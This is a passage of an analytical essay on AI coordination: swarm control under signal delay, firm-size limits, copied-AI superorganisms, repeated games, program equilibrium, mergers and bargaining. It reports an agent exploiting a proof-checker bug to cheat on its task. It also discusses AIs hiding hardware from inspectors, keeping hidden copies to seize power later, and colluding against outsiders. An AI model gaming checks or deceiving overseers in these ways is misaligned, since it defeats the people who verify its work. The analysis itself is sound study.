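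Distance makes it harder for a central mind to control a swarm. The swarm has to keep adjusting its orbits, or its parts begin to collide and the fragments cause further collisions. Curtis and colleagues cite calculations in which a neglected swarm destroys itself within as little as a few orbits. At one parsec, a few orbits take about 100,000 years, so a central mind would have plenty of time to plan the adjustments. But if a machine on the shell saw debris approaching, advice from the centre would take more than six years to arrive, which would be too late. The machine would need to handle emergencies itself, including unforeseen ones, so its builders would have good reason to give it considerable intelligence.

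The case for filling the leftover space with other minds is strong across light-years but fairly weak on a single planet, where a question and its answer can cross the full distance in less than a tenth of a second. A central mind could control simple machines all over the Earth and still react about as fast as a person. The case is stronger if the work on the planet is extremely fast.

### Many minds can share one set of goals

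Even if a swarm needed a capable mind in every region, delay would not give those minds different goals. The builder could put a copy of the same AI in each region. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible future like this, in which huge collectives of similar AIs constantly share what they know and cooperate to an extreme degree. They also describe one in which an enormous number of diverse AIs organize themselves through competitive markets.

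Delay can still make copies look like rivals, as the sites on the Earth and the Moon would if both promised the same fuel. One way to tell such copies from real rivals is to ask what would happen if each side learned everything the other knew. The two sites would fix their mistake at once, because they care about their total sales and not about which of them makes the sale. Sites owned by competing companies would each still want the fuel for their own customer.

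Large groups of AI agents can already work together without a central mind. Pathways AI's *coasean economics of agent swarms* describes a recent case in which 1,200 agents pursued their goals through a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages. Some agents directed smaller teams, but no single decision-maker ran the whole group. However, the agents had fast links and worked together only briefly compared with a swarm around a star, so the case is poor evidence about copies whose messages take years to reach one another.

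A shared assignment isn't always enough to keep a group united, even at close range. Genewein and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof-checking software that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, but other agents then denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and staged a boycott. Signal delay can't explain this split. Perhaps the agents disagreed about what counted as doing the task properly, a difference in goals that couldn't be seen from the assignment alone.

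Separate goals are much more likely to come from the way people build and reward AIs than from the distance between them. Rival companies and governments already build AIs to serve different interests. Selection could also produce separate goals, so the methods that suit a slow network carry a risk. Each region of a swarm can keep the designs that do best at an assigned task without changing the task. But if it keeps whichever minds gather the most energy, minds that want energy for themselves will multiply.

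Curtis and colleagues suggest that the slow upper layers of a Dyson Mind could shape the goals and incentives of the fast lower ones. This could keep the regions working toward a common goal, but it could also make them compete if the upper layers rewarded each region only for its own output. Distance would still matter indirectly, because changes in a region's goals would take longer to notice and correct, and over long periods copies might come to value different things.

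## Would AIs face the coordination costs that limit firms and states?

Whether many minds can do the work of one large one depends on their coordination costs, meaning what the group loses to communication, supervision, error and conflicting goals. In human organizations, these costs can stop growth that would otherwise compound. An empire that conquers a province gains taxes and soldiers that help it conquer the next, yet no ancient empire conquered the world. The December 2025 talk in San Diego attributed this to a pharaoh's dependence on other people, since a general might decide to become pharaoh and an official might keep the taxes. It proposed that AIs able to copy themselves could escape most of these costs, and so grow into much larger units than any firm or state.

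### Why the whole economy isn't one firm

Coase (1937) asked in *The Nature of the Firm* why firms exist if market prices can coordinate production, and why one big firm doesn't produce everything. Lenin had said Russia would run its economy like one big factory. Coase (1991) recalled in *The Institutional Structure of Production* that many Western economists thought this impossible, even though the West had some very large factories that worked by planning.

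His answer was that markets and management both have costs. To use a market, a buyer has to discover prices, negotiate, write contracts and settle disputes. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. But as a firm takes on more work, that work usually becomes more varied and spread out, and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and materials. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

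Williamson (2014), in *The limits of firms*, asks why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. The large firm could buy the small ones, let them run as before, and step in only when central direction would help. One obstacle is incentives. A shop owner who keeps the profits has more reason to work hard than a branch manager on a salary, and a head office that can change the manager's bonus will find it hard to convince the manager that it never will.

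Loyalties also shift as an organization grows. Everyone's job depends on the firm's success in a firm of five people, but in a firm of 100,000, one employee's work hardly affects whether the firm survives, and promotion depends on impressing the right managers. Even someone who cares about the firm has to win internal contests to get anything done. Supervisors also find it harder to notice employees who serve only their own interests.

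### What gets lost on the way down

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modeled a limit on firm size that would exist even if everyone in the firm were loyal. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which people passed a story or picture along a chain. In one, eighteen people redrew an owl, each working from the previous person's sketch, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Orders passed down a hierarchy and reports passed up it can change in the same way. Also, when a firm expands, a top manager who is already fully busy can learn about a new division only by giving up some detail about the old ones.

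Let α be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If α is the same at every level, the fraction that survives from the top of a hierarchy with n levels to the bottom is

A = α^(n−1)

The exponent is n − 1 because seven levels have six handovers between them. If each handover preserves 90%, six preserve 53%. If each preserves 99%, six preserve 94%, but sixty preserve only 55%.

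This loss can make growth unprofitable. Suppose each manager directs ten subordinates, α is 90%, and a perfectly directed worker would produce output worth twice the worker's cost, which includes a share of the managers' pay. The profit in the last column is in units of one worker's cost.

| Handovers | Workers at the bottom | Intent preserved | Output per unit of cost | Total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
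| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | 1.18 | 18,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 53% | 1.06 | 63,000 |
| 7 | 10 million | 48% | 0.96 | −430,000 |

The firm does best with a million workers, and one more level turns its profit into a large loss. Raising α to 99% moves the best number of handovers from six to 68. A firm would then need 10^68 workers to reach the limit, far more than the roughly 10^50 atoms in the Earth. Ten handovers are enough to direct ten billion workers, and at 99% they would preserve 90% of the original intent. So if AIs could make each handover this reliable, control loss of this kind would hardly limit any organization on Earth.

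Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, argue that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated an honest superior and an honest subordinate who slightly misunderstand each other. The superior bases her questions on what she already knows, so a poor understanding of the situation leads to poor questions, and the answers make her understanding worse. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly and permanently within 100 rounds of decisions, and in the other two it collapsed later.

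But the collapse depended on the assumption that bad questions do disproportionate damage to the answers, which was based on experiments in which people distorted a message more when it made less sense to them. When the quality of the answers fell only in proportion to the quality of the questions, there was no collapse. An AI superior that could search the original records without having to know whom to ask might avoid the collapse.

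Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that hierarchy puts no limit on a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this and cite a mathematical refutation. It would be easy to check on AIs without their knowing, since a supervisor could inspect their records at any time, but surprise checks reduce laziness, not misunderstanding.

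### Sending a copy instead of a general

According to the San Diego talk, an AI could send out a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it by exchanging internal states, the numbers a model computes as it works, rather than words. A pharaoh who could send a copy of himself would have less reason to fear a revolt. AIs might also read one another's thoughts well enough to make deception nearly impossible. The talk compared the result to the origin of multicellular life, when single cells formed bodies many orders of magnitude larger than themselves.

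The 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* uses Google as an example. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee about 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the software and answer every customer. A larger central AI would absorb what the copies learned. The firm could also copy whole teams that worked well together, which human firms can't do. The essay predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", although its author is only 25% sure that the overall picture is roughly right.

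Copying would certainly remove some of the losses Williamson describes. Eighteen computers can pass on a drawing of an owl in turn without changing a dot, and the top of a hierarchy can send the same file to every level at once. If the branch managers have exactly the same goals as the head office, they don't need a share of the profits to motivate them. A firm of copies might therefore do what a collection of small firms can do, and more.

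The analogy with bodies supports part of this. Nearly all the cells in an animal descend from one fertilized egg and carry almost the same genes, so a liver cell that never produces offspring still helps pass on copies of its genes. Copies of an AI with shared goals would be in a similar position. But cooperation between cells can break down, and the talk predicted a "mind cancer" in which some members start to reproduce for their own benefit. It also suggested an alternative model based on slime molds, whose cells live separately, come together to reproduce, and then disperse again.

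### Superorganisms and clans

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how a group of copied emulations might stay united. Emulations are programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do their work. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

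The economic advantage comes from saving an emulation's state when it is most alert and well rested. An employer could run a fresh copy of that state for each short job, then delete it to make room for the next. Shulman estimates that this could raise productivity severalfold on jobs of under an hour. Researchers could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best students and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would consent to being deleted, whereas workers who cared about their own survival would try to escape.

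Saved states could also keep the group loyal. Its leaders could put copies of a saved state through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, then use only states whose copies passed. Each copy would work for a limited time and agree to deletion before its values had time to drift. Animals have a comparable safeguard because each generation starts from a single cell, so most of the mutations that build up in a body are not passed on.

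Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would make them suitable. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to promote solidarity among them. If A is about to split into B and C, and cares equally about both, A will usually want B and C to care about each other.

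A group of AIs that has solved its internal conflicts may be more willing to attack its neighbors. Shulman imagines a power that can destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. For ordinary individuals, that means a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism that can rebuild its hardware from the spoils and restore its members from saved states, the loss would be no worse than the routine deletion of copies.

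The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes looser groups. In its imagined economy, most workers are emulations of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, and all the copies of one person form a clan. Clan members trust one another more than they trust outsiders and have an interest in protecting the clan's reputation, but each has its own job and life. Members of different clans still work together in firms.

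Clans would make it easier for their members to cooperate, but they could also divide loyalties within a firm in a new way. If an accountant and the auditor who checks the books belong to the same clan, the firm can't rely on the auditor to report fraud.

### What copying doesn't solve

Agents that share a goal can still lose information when they condense what they know into short messages, as the teams in the experiments by Kim and colleagues did. Exchanging internal states could help reduce that loss. *Mindmeld*, a short essay, argues that bandwidth and the accuracy of copying largely determine whether separate units fuse into a superorganism. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, and the best optical fiber carries up to 10 trillion. The essay calls the fiber figure a wild overestimate of what AIs could use, because they also have to process what they receive. It suggests a rate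 in the megabits per second. One million bits per second would still be about 26,000 times as fast as speech.

Fast links are useful only if the receiver understands what arrives. The numbers inside a model get their meaning from that model's weights, so an internal state that makes sense to an exact copy may be useless to a separately trained model. *Mindmeld* lists this as a limit that further training might ease. Copies that kept learning in different jobs could gradually lose the ability to understand one another's internal states, unless they regularly averaged their weights or trained specifically to stay compatible. *What fully automated firms will look like* adds that AIs may do better to keep communicating in something like words, because having to compress a thought can turn raw information into insight.

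Even if messages are perfect, the center of an organization can't read them all. A million AIs that each produce 50 tokens per second would send the center 50 million per second. A central AI that could read 50,000 per second would have to ignore 99.9% of them or rely on summaries. The firm could run a thousand central copies to read everything, but each would know only a thousandth of what was happening, and they would have to coordinate with one another. Copying therefore doesn't remove the loss Williamson described in managers who trade detail for breadth.

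The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related objection to central planning in 1945. Much of the knowledge an economy needs is local, short-lived or hard to put into words, such as which truck is about to make a trip half empty. He argued that no "single mind" could have all of it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model what happens when AI makes this knowledge easier to move. Their example is a headquarters with two local managers, such as the managers of two cafes in a chain. Let λ be how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafes' assets together, and let α now be the share of the effort's ordinary value that the manager could get without headquarters. If local knowledge is not an obstacle, central ownership is sure to produce more when

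λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could get a fifth of the value on their own, for instance, coordination would have to make their effort more than 1.6 times as productive to guarantee this result. (Central ownership can also win below that level.)

When only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the result reverses, and local ownership produces more. A manager who owns the cafe keeps some income if relations with headquarters break down, and so has more reason to learn the neighborhood's tastes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is making it possible to move such knowledge to headquarters. Walmart, for example, can analyze sales from all its stores in one place and may know more about local demand than a shopkeeper does. An AI copy that shared headquarters' goals wouldn't need the incentive of ownership. Headquarters would still benefit from leaving decisions to that copy whenever local knowledge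 went out of date before the copy could send it.

Copies in different roles also come to believe different things. A copy in sales hears every day from customers who want faster delivery, while a copy in safety studies near-accidents. They may give opposite advice even though both want the firm to do well. Deleting copies after an hour, as in Shulman's plan, would limit these differences but also discard what the copies had learned. If each new copy needs ten minutes to read up on the job, it spends a sixth of its hour reading, and on a project with a long history, reading could take up most of the hour. Shulman suggests saving new states after a copy has learned something, but the firm would then have to test the loyalty of each new state.

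If each copy briefs its successor instead, Williamson's arithmetic applies over time. With 99% of the instructions preserved at each briefing, 55% of the originals would remain after sixty briefings, which would take two and a half days at one an hour. Rereading the original instructions would prevent most of this loss, provided they still fit the situation.

Copies are also poor at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses one error in ten. Three reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would all miss only one error in a thousand, but three identical copies might all miss nearly one in ten. A false argument that persuaded one manager might persuade all 30,000. The firm could use a different kind of AI as a reviewer, but that AI might be unable to read the copies' internal states and might not share their goals. The firm would then face some of the coordination costs that copying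 was meant to avoid.

### Larger firms or smaller ones?

If AI makes it cheaper to manage work within a firm, it may also make it cheaper to buy work from outside. Coase noticed this with the telephone, which helps managers direct distant offices and buyers find suppliers. Suppose that, apart from the work itself, a firm would spend $12 to manage a task in-house or $10 to arrange to buy it from outside. If AI cuts these costs to $3 and $5, the firm will take over the task, but if it cuts them to $3 and $1, the firm will keep buying.

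Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with this, although studies linking concentration to technology have mostly looked at older information systems. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts the opposite in fields where knowledge changes quickly, with business moving from large firms to very specialized agents connected by thin layers of shared rules. The outcome depends on how coordination costs grow with the number of agents. If each pair of agents needs its own arrangement, 1,000 agents need 499,500 arrangements, but if they all share one set of rules, each agent only has to follow those rules.

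*What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that firms will become much larger, but that a single one probably won't take over the economy. This is because a firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses provide an outside test of those plans. The essay also predicts that conflicts of interest will get worse between the AIs that run a firm and its shareholders, who would know no more than they do now. Copying would remove the conflict between managers and workers without giving shareholders any more control over either.

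A firm with no competitors could try to replace the market's test with an internal one by giving more computing power to the departments that performed best. But departments that wanted more computing power would then have a reason to exaggerate their results and hide useful knowledge from one another. The firm could avoid this only if its members continued to care more about the whole firm's results than about their own department's share of the computing power.

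## When would separate AIs gain by cooperating?

AIs with different goals often have a reason to cheat one another, while copies that share a goal have none, though they can still waste effort. In the earlier example, two AIs meet only once, and each wants computing time for itself. Both arm and get 1 hour each, although they could have had 3 hours each by trading. Trading might be safe if they dealt with each other repeatedly, could read each other's code, had enforceable contracts, or merged.

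### The threat of losing future trade

Suppose the two AIs play round after round, with no known last round. Each trades until the other arms, then arms in every later round. In each round, an AI gets 5 (T, for temptation) if it arms while the other trades, 3 (R, for reward) if both trade, 1 (P, for punishment) if both arm, and 0 if it trades while the other arms. The discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff one round away is worth now, as a fraction of the same payoff received now. It is below 1 if an AI is impatient or if the game might end.

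Trading forever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). An AI that arms now gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Trading is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5

So trade can last if each AI values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But patience doesn't guarantee trade, because if each AI expects the other to arm every time, neither gains by being the only one to trade.

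### When punishment comes late

Now suppose a cheat collects T for k rounds before the other side's response takes effect. Those rounds are worth T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ), and the punishment that follows is worth δ^k P/(1 − δ). Comparing the total with R/(1 − δ) gives

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the same payoffs, the AIs need much more patience as k grows.

| Rounds before punishment (k) | Lowest δ that sustains trade |
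| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 |

At a fixed distance, k is larger for faster minds. If one AI is on the Earth and the other on the Moon, the news of cheating and the response to it take a total of 2.6 seconds to travel. With one-second rounds, k is about 3. If both AIs run a million times faster and each round lasts a microsecond, k is 2.6 million, and δ has to be at least 0.9999997.

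Speed may hinder cooperation less than it seems to. An AI that discounts future payoffs by calendar time loses almost nothing by waiting a microsecond, so its δ per round rises as the rounds get shorter. The two effects cancel, and only the value a payoff loses in 2.6 seconds matters. Speed makes cooperation harder only if impatience, or the risk that the AIs will stop dealing with each other, grows with the amount of thinking done.

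*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that lower interest rates, shorter rounds and faster reports all help cooperation in the same way if players can see perfectly what their partners did. When reports are unreliable and interest rates are low, however, shorter rounds and faster reports make cooperation harder. A single bad report might be bad luck, but a batch of a hundred reports gives players much better evidence about whether someone cheated. Delaying reports can therefore help if it stops players from punishing partners who didn't cheat.

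Over interstellar distances, the delay matters even to patient AIs. With the payoffs above, cooperation lasts only if a future payoff keeps at least half its value until the punishment arrives. If there is a 1% chance each year that an outside event ends the partnership, the value of future trade halves in 69 years. A round trip at light speed can take no longer than that, so the partners can be at most about 34 light-years apart. For partners on opposite sides of the Milky Way, about 100,000 light-years across, the yearly chance would have to be below one in 288,000.

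Close neighbors can make up for some of this. Kinateder's *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (2009) gives an example with three players, who each get 3 if all cooperate and 1 if none do, while a lone cheat gets 4. If everyone sees every move immediately, δ has to be at least 1/3. If two of the players learn about each other's moves one round late, the minimum rises to 0.414. But however long the delay, it stays below 1/2 as long as someone sees each player's moves immediately, because that neighbor's response cuts the cheat's payoff to 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. A cluster of nearby AIs could likewise police its members on behalf of distant partners, unless the neighbors shared in the profits of cheating.

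Delays may also vary unpredictably. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) show in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* that players who are patient enough can still cooperate if they wait before responding, so that late reports have time to arrive.

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how reaction time affects cooperation between people. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and earned money continuously. When they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, the median pair usually cooperated about 90% of the time. When their choices counted only eight times a minute, they cooperated less than half as much, and when they had a single choice, they almost never cooperated. In further sessions, cooperation fell almost in a straight line as the reaction lag grew, and it never became established when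 the lag was 15 seconds or more.

The students knew when each game would end. In theory, this should have ruled out cooperation, because cheating is best in the last moment, so it is also best in the moment before, and so on back to the start. In practice, students gained little by cheating early because their partners responded quickly. In the model that Friedman and Oprea fitted to their results, the effect of a lag depends on its share of the whole game. If AIs behaved similarly, a lag of 2.6 seconds would be trivial in a partnership that lasted for years, while a lag of 20 years could ruin one that both sides expected to last for 80. These examples extrapolate a long way from one-minute games between students.

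### Programs that read each other

Software may be able to cooperate even in a single encounter. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines a game in which each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other. If both players submit a program that trades with an exact copy of itself and arms against anything else, both trade and get 3. A player who submits a different program faces an opponent that arms, and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, however little they value future payoffs.

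This rule is weak because it requires an exact match. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a single comment in one program's code makes the other program defect, even though the change doesn't affect what the code does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

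They propose a program called FairBot, which trades if it can prove that its opponent will trade with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, and it seems they might just as well both arm. A result in mathematical logic, Löb's theorem, shows that they will trade. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument runs as follows:

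1. Let P be the statement that FairBot trades with FairBot.
2. By its own rule, FairBot trades if it finds a proof that its opponent will. Here the opponent is also FairBot, so if P is provable, P is true.
3. The formal system can confirm this from FairBot's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Each FairBot finds the proof, and both trade.

This works even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different programming languages. FairBot also never trades with a program that arms against it, provided its formal system proves only true statements. But it trades with programs that trade with anyone, so it gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by arming. A variant, PrudentBot, avoids this by trading only if it can also prove that the opponent arms against a program that always arms.

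A program could also simulate its opponent to see what the opponent will do, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and they never end. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this with a program that has a small probability of trading without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's response to it and copies that response. If the probability is 1%, the chain of simulations ends after about a hundred levels on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that such programs respond identically to any two opponents that behave identically.

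Here is what each program does against four opponents.

| Program | Its exact copy | Its copy with one comment changed | One that always trades | One that always arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | Trades | Arms | Arms | Arms |
| FairBot | Trades | Trades | Trades | Arms |
| PrudentBot | Trades | Trades | Arms | Arms |
| Oesterheld's program | Trades | Trades | Trades | Arms, with a small chance of trading |

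Practical attempts have been less successful. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analyzing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but the strategies were short programs written by people, and nobody had designed them to fool a reader.

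### Can an AI trust the code it reads?

Today's leading AIs are mostly huge tables of numbers, and nobody can reliably read their intentions from those numbers. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs trusting each other after reading each other's source code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. An AI could instead hand a decision, such as whether to use its weapons, to a short program that its partner can read. But the partner would still have to know that the program really controls the weapons and that the AI can't override it.

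An AI could also hide hardware. It might show its partner a peaceful program on a thousand processors while another thousand ran a hostile one somewhere else, and the partner couldn't detect the second program by reading the first. Computers give off heat, so a large, fast one would be hard to hide from a nearby inspector, but a small, slow one or a store of weapons would be much easier to hide. Even an honest AI ten light-years away can show only the code it was running ten years ago.

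Barasz and colleagues ask whether their result means that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a single encounter, and answer "no, not yet." Their setup assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the result to agents with limited computing resources, but those agents would still need code they could trust.

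### Deposits and contracts

A contract can remove the gain from cheating. Suppose each AI deposits 3 hours of computing time with a third party, which keeps the deposit of any AI that arms. If the other AI trades, arming now brings 5 − 3 = 2 hours, less than the 3 from trading. If the other AI arms, arming brings 1 − 3 = −2 hours, less than the 0 from trading. Each AI therefore does better by trading whatever the other does, and any deposit above 2 hours would have the same effect.

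The third party must be able to detect arming, strong enough to keep the deposit, and honest enough to return it if neither side arms. Companies can rely on courts for this, but the two most powerful AIs in the world might have no third party strong enough to do it. The AIs could also use a mediator. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of getting AI agents to cooperate, uses mediators whose full plan of action is public in advance. Like the deposit holder, a mediator would need the AIs to keep to its decisions.

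A contract that benefits its parties may hurt everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers promising to match competitors' prices, which can keep prices at the monopoly level. Faster reactions can have a similar effect. Airlines used a computer system to adjust their prices quickly and monitor their rivals' prices, which cost consumers up to $2 billion, according to the US Department of Justice.

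### Merging two sets of goals

Two or more agents merge when they replace themselves with one that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai suggests that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions, and would then need no laws to prevent conflict among themselves.

Suppose A wants to map the stars, B wants to breed orchids, and they control 100 units of energy a year between them. As rivals, each has 50 units but spends 20 on defense against the other, which leaves 30 for its goal. Suppose also that each values every doubling of its energy equally, so that x units are worth ln x. A merged agent that gives A's goal the weight w and B's goal 1 − w would choose A's share of the energy, x, to maximize

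w ln x + (1 − w) ln(100 − x)

The maximum is at x = 100w, so each goal gets energy in proportion to its weight. With equal weights, each gets 50 units instead of 30. Both AIs gain from any merger that gives A a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. They would still have to bargain over the exact weight, since any extra energy one gets within this range comes from the other's share.

The result depends on how the AIs value energy. If each extra unit were worth as much as the last, the merged agent would put all 100 units into whichever goal had the greater weight. The AI whose goal had the smaller weight would refuse to merge, so the two would have to agree on how to divide the energy instead.

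Different beliefs complicate the choice of weights. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

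A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's wishes fixed weights cannot deliver 27 to both. Critch and Russell prove that under the best agreements, the robot instead multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake. The weights stay fixed only if the parties have the same beliefs.

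If the agent formed by merging the star-mapper and the orchid-breeder observes something that A had considered 90% likely and B only 10% likely, A's share rises from 50 units to 90 and B's falls to 10. Both agreed to this because each expected to be right. But B now has less than the 30 units it had as a rival, and it would leave if it could. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such agreements work only if the parties still honor them after the bets have settled. AIs could reduce the problem by sharing their evidence before they agree on weights, so that they have less to bet on.

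The main advantage of a merger over a contract is that if the original AIs no longer exist, no one remains who would want to leave. The merged agent upholds the agreement because its own goals are the combination they chose. The handover is still risky, though. A might build a successor that secretly favored star maps, or keep a hidden copy of itself with enough hardware to take over later. To limit what either could gain at any one step, the AIs could hand over their resources in a hundred small steps and stop at the first sign of cheating. That protection would fail if one step gave either side enough power to seize the rest.

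An AI may also lack a utility function that anyone could separate from the rest of it and combine with another AI's. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* describes this as increasingly plausible, in which case AIs would be little better at merging than people are. Some pairs of AIs couldn't merge even if their goals were clear. Wei Dai argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it would seemingly be unable to merge with one that doesn't.

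Merging reduces the number of separate goals, but it can't remove signal delay. If A and B are ten light-years apart, their merged successor would have to be at least two minds with the same goals, unless it abandoned one of the sites.

### Why bargain with a weaker rival?

An AI that expects to win a war may still prefer a deal, because wars destroy resources. Suppose A and B are fighting over 100 units of energy, A has a 90% chance of winning, and the war would destroy 20 units. A can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 units from fighting, and B can expect 8. Any deal that gives A between 72 and 92 units, and B the rest, leaves both better off than a war would. A would have nothing to gain from a deal only if it were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing.

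Even so, the AIs might fail to agree:

- They may disagree about the odds. If B thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, it expects 32 units from a war. A still wants at least 72, and together they want 104 units when there are only 100.
- Surprise may be too valuable. If whoever strikes first has a 90% chance of winning, each expects 72 units from striking first. No division of 100 units can give both of them that much.
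- The stronger side may be unable to commit itself. A can promise B 20 units a year, but if A keeps growing, it can later demand them back. B may prefer to fight now at poor odds than later at worse ones.

AIs that could inspect each other's forces might agree on the odds, but an inspection can also show a rival where to attack. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* studies programs that help with this by revealing private information only under conditions their owners set in advance. Those conditions can depend on the other side's program. Disclosure can't fix the other two problems, and an accurate picture of A's forces might even convince B that it has to strike first. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges (2021) argues that failed bargaining between AI systems could be an existential risk, and that aligning each system would not be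 enough to prevent it.

### Which conditions does distance weaken?

Beren Millidge, who gave the December 2025 talk in San Diego, listed six conditions under which competing agents develop human-like cooperative values. Most of these conditions matter for cooperation of any kind.

| Condition | Why it helps | Effect of distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roughly equal power | No one can simply dictate to the rest | Mixed: distant AIs are harder to conquer, but a rival can grow for years before anyone hears of it |
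| Positive-sum dealings | There is something to gain from trade | Weakens trade in energy and materials more than trade in ideas |
| Ways to prevent cheating and deception | Honest agents don't lose out | Weakens: evidence is out of date and punishment comes late |
| Memory and reputation | Cheating costs future partners | Leaves memory intact but slows the spread of reputation |
| Communication bandwidth | Agents can negotiate and plan together | Weakens: long links carry less for the same power |
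| Limited computing power | Agents rely on general rules such as "don't steal" | Little or none |

Having values depends more on limited computing power than cooperating does. Agents that could calculate exactly when cheating benefits them would not need general rules, but they might find that it never does, and so cooperate anyway.

Millidge expects AIs to do well on several of the other conditions, because they could have longer time horizons, better memories and direct access to each other's thoughts. He is less sure about equal power and positive-sum dealings. Two AIs that each care about only one thing may have fewer opportunities to trade than people, who want many things at different times, and scarce resources could reduce those opportunities further. But he also points out that an AI more powerful than any single rival may not be more powerful than all of them combined, so it might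 still have to cooperate if they could join forces against it.

Distance makes such an alliance harder to organize. If the leader is ten light-years from each of its rivals and the rivals are twenty light-years from one another, the rivals need at least forty years to exchange a proposal and an answer, or sixty if the answer has to be confirmed before anyone moves. The leader could attack one of them in the meantime.

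But distance also slows attacks, so the gains from cheating come late as well. An attacker ten light-years away needs at least ten years to arrive, and much longer at the speeds a heavy fleet could manage. If a victim broadcasts what happened, the news travels at the speed of light, so every other neighbor learns what the attacker did before its fleet can reach them.

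## Does scarcity push a growing population of AIs into competition?

Two AIs that agree to divide a star's energy can still run short if both keep copying themselves. Thomas Malthus raised a similar worry about people in 1798. As ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) summarizes his argument, population grows exponentially while the resources that sustain it grow only linearly, so population eventually outgrows them.

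Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explains that living standards have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Human populations grow slowly because many couples want fewer children than they could support, and a newborn takes about fifteen years to mature. Neither limit applies to software. A copy is ready for work at once, and Bostrom thinks a population of uploads (emulations of human brains) could double in days or less.

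### How copying lowers pay

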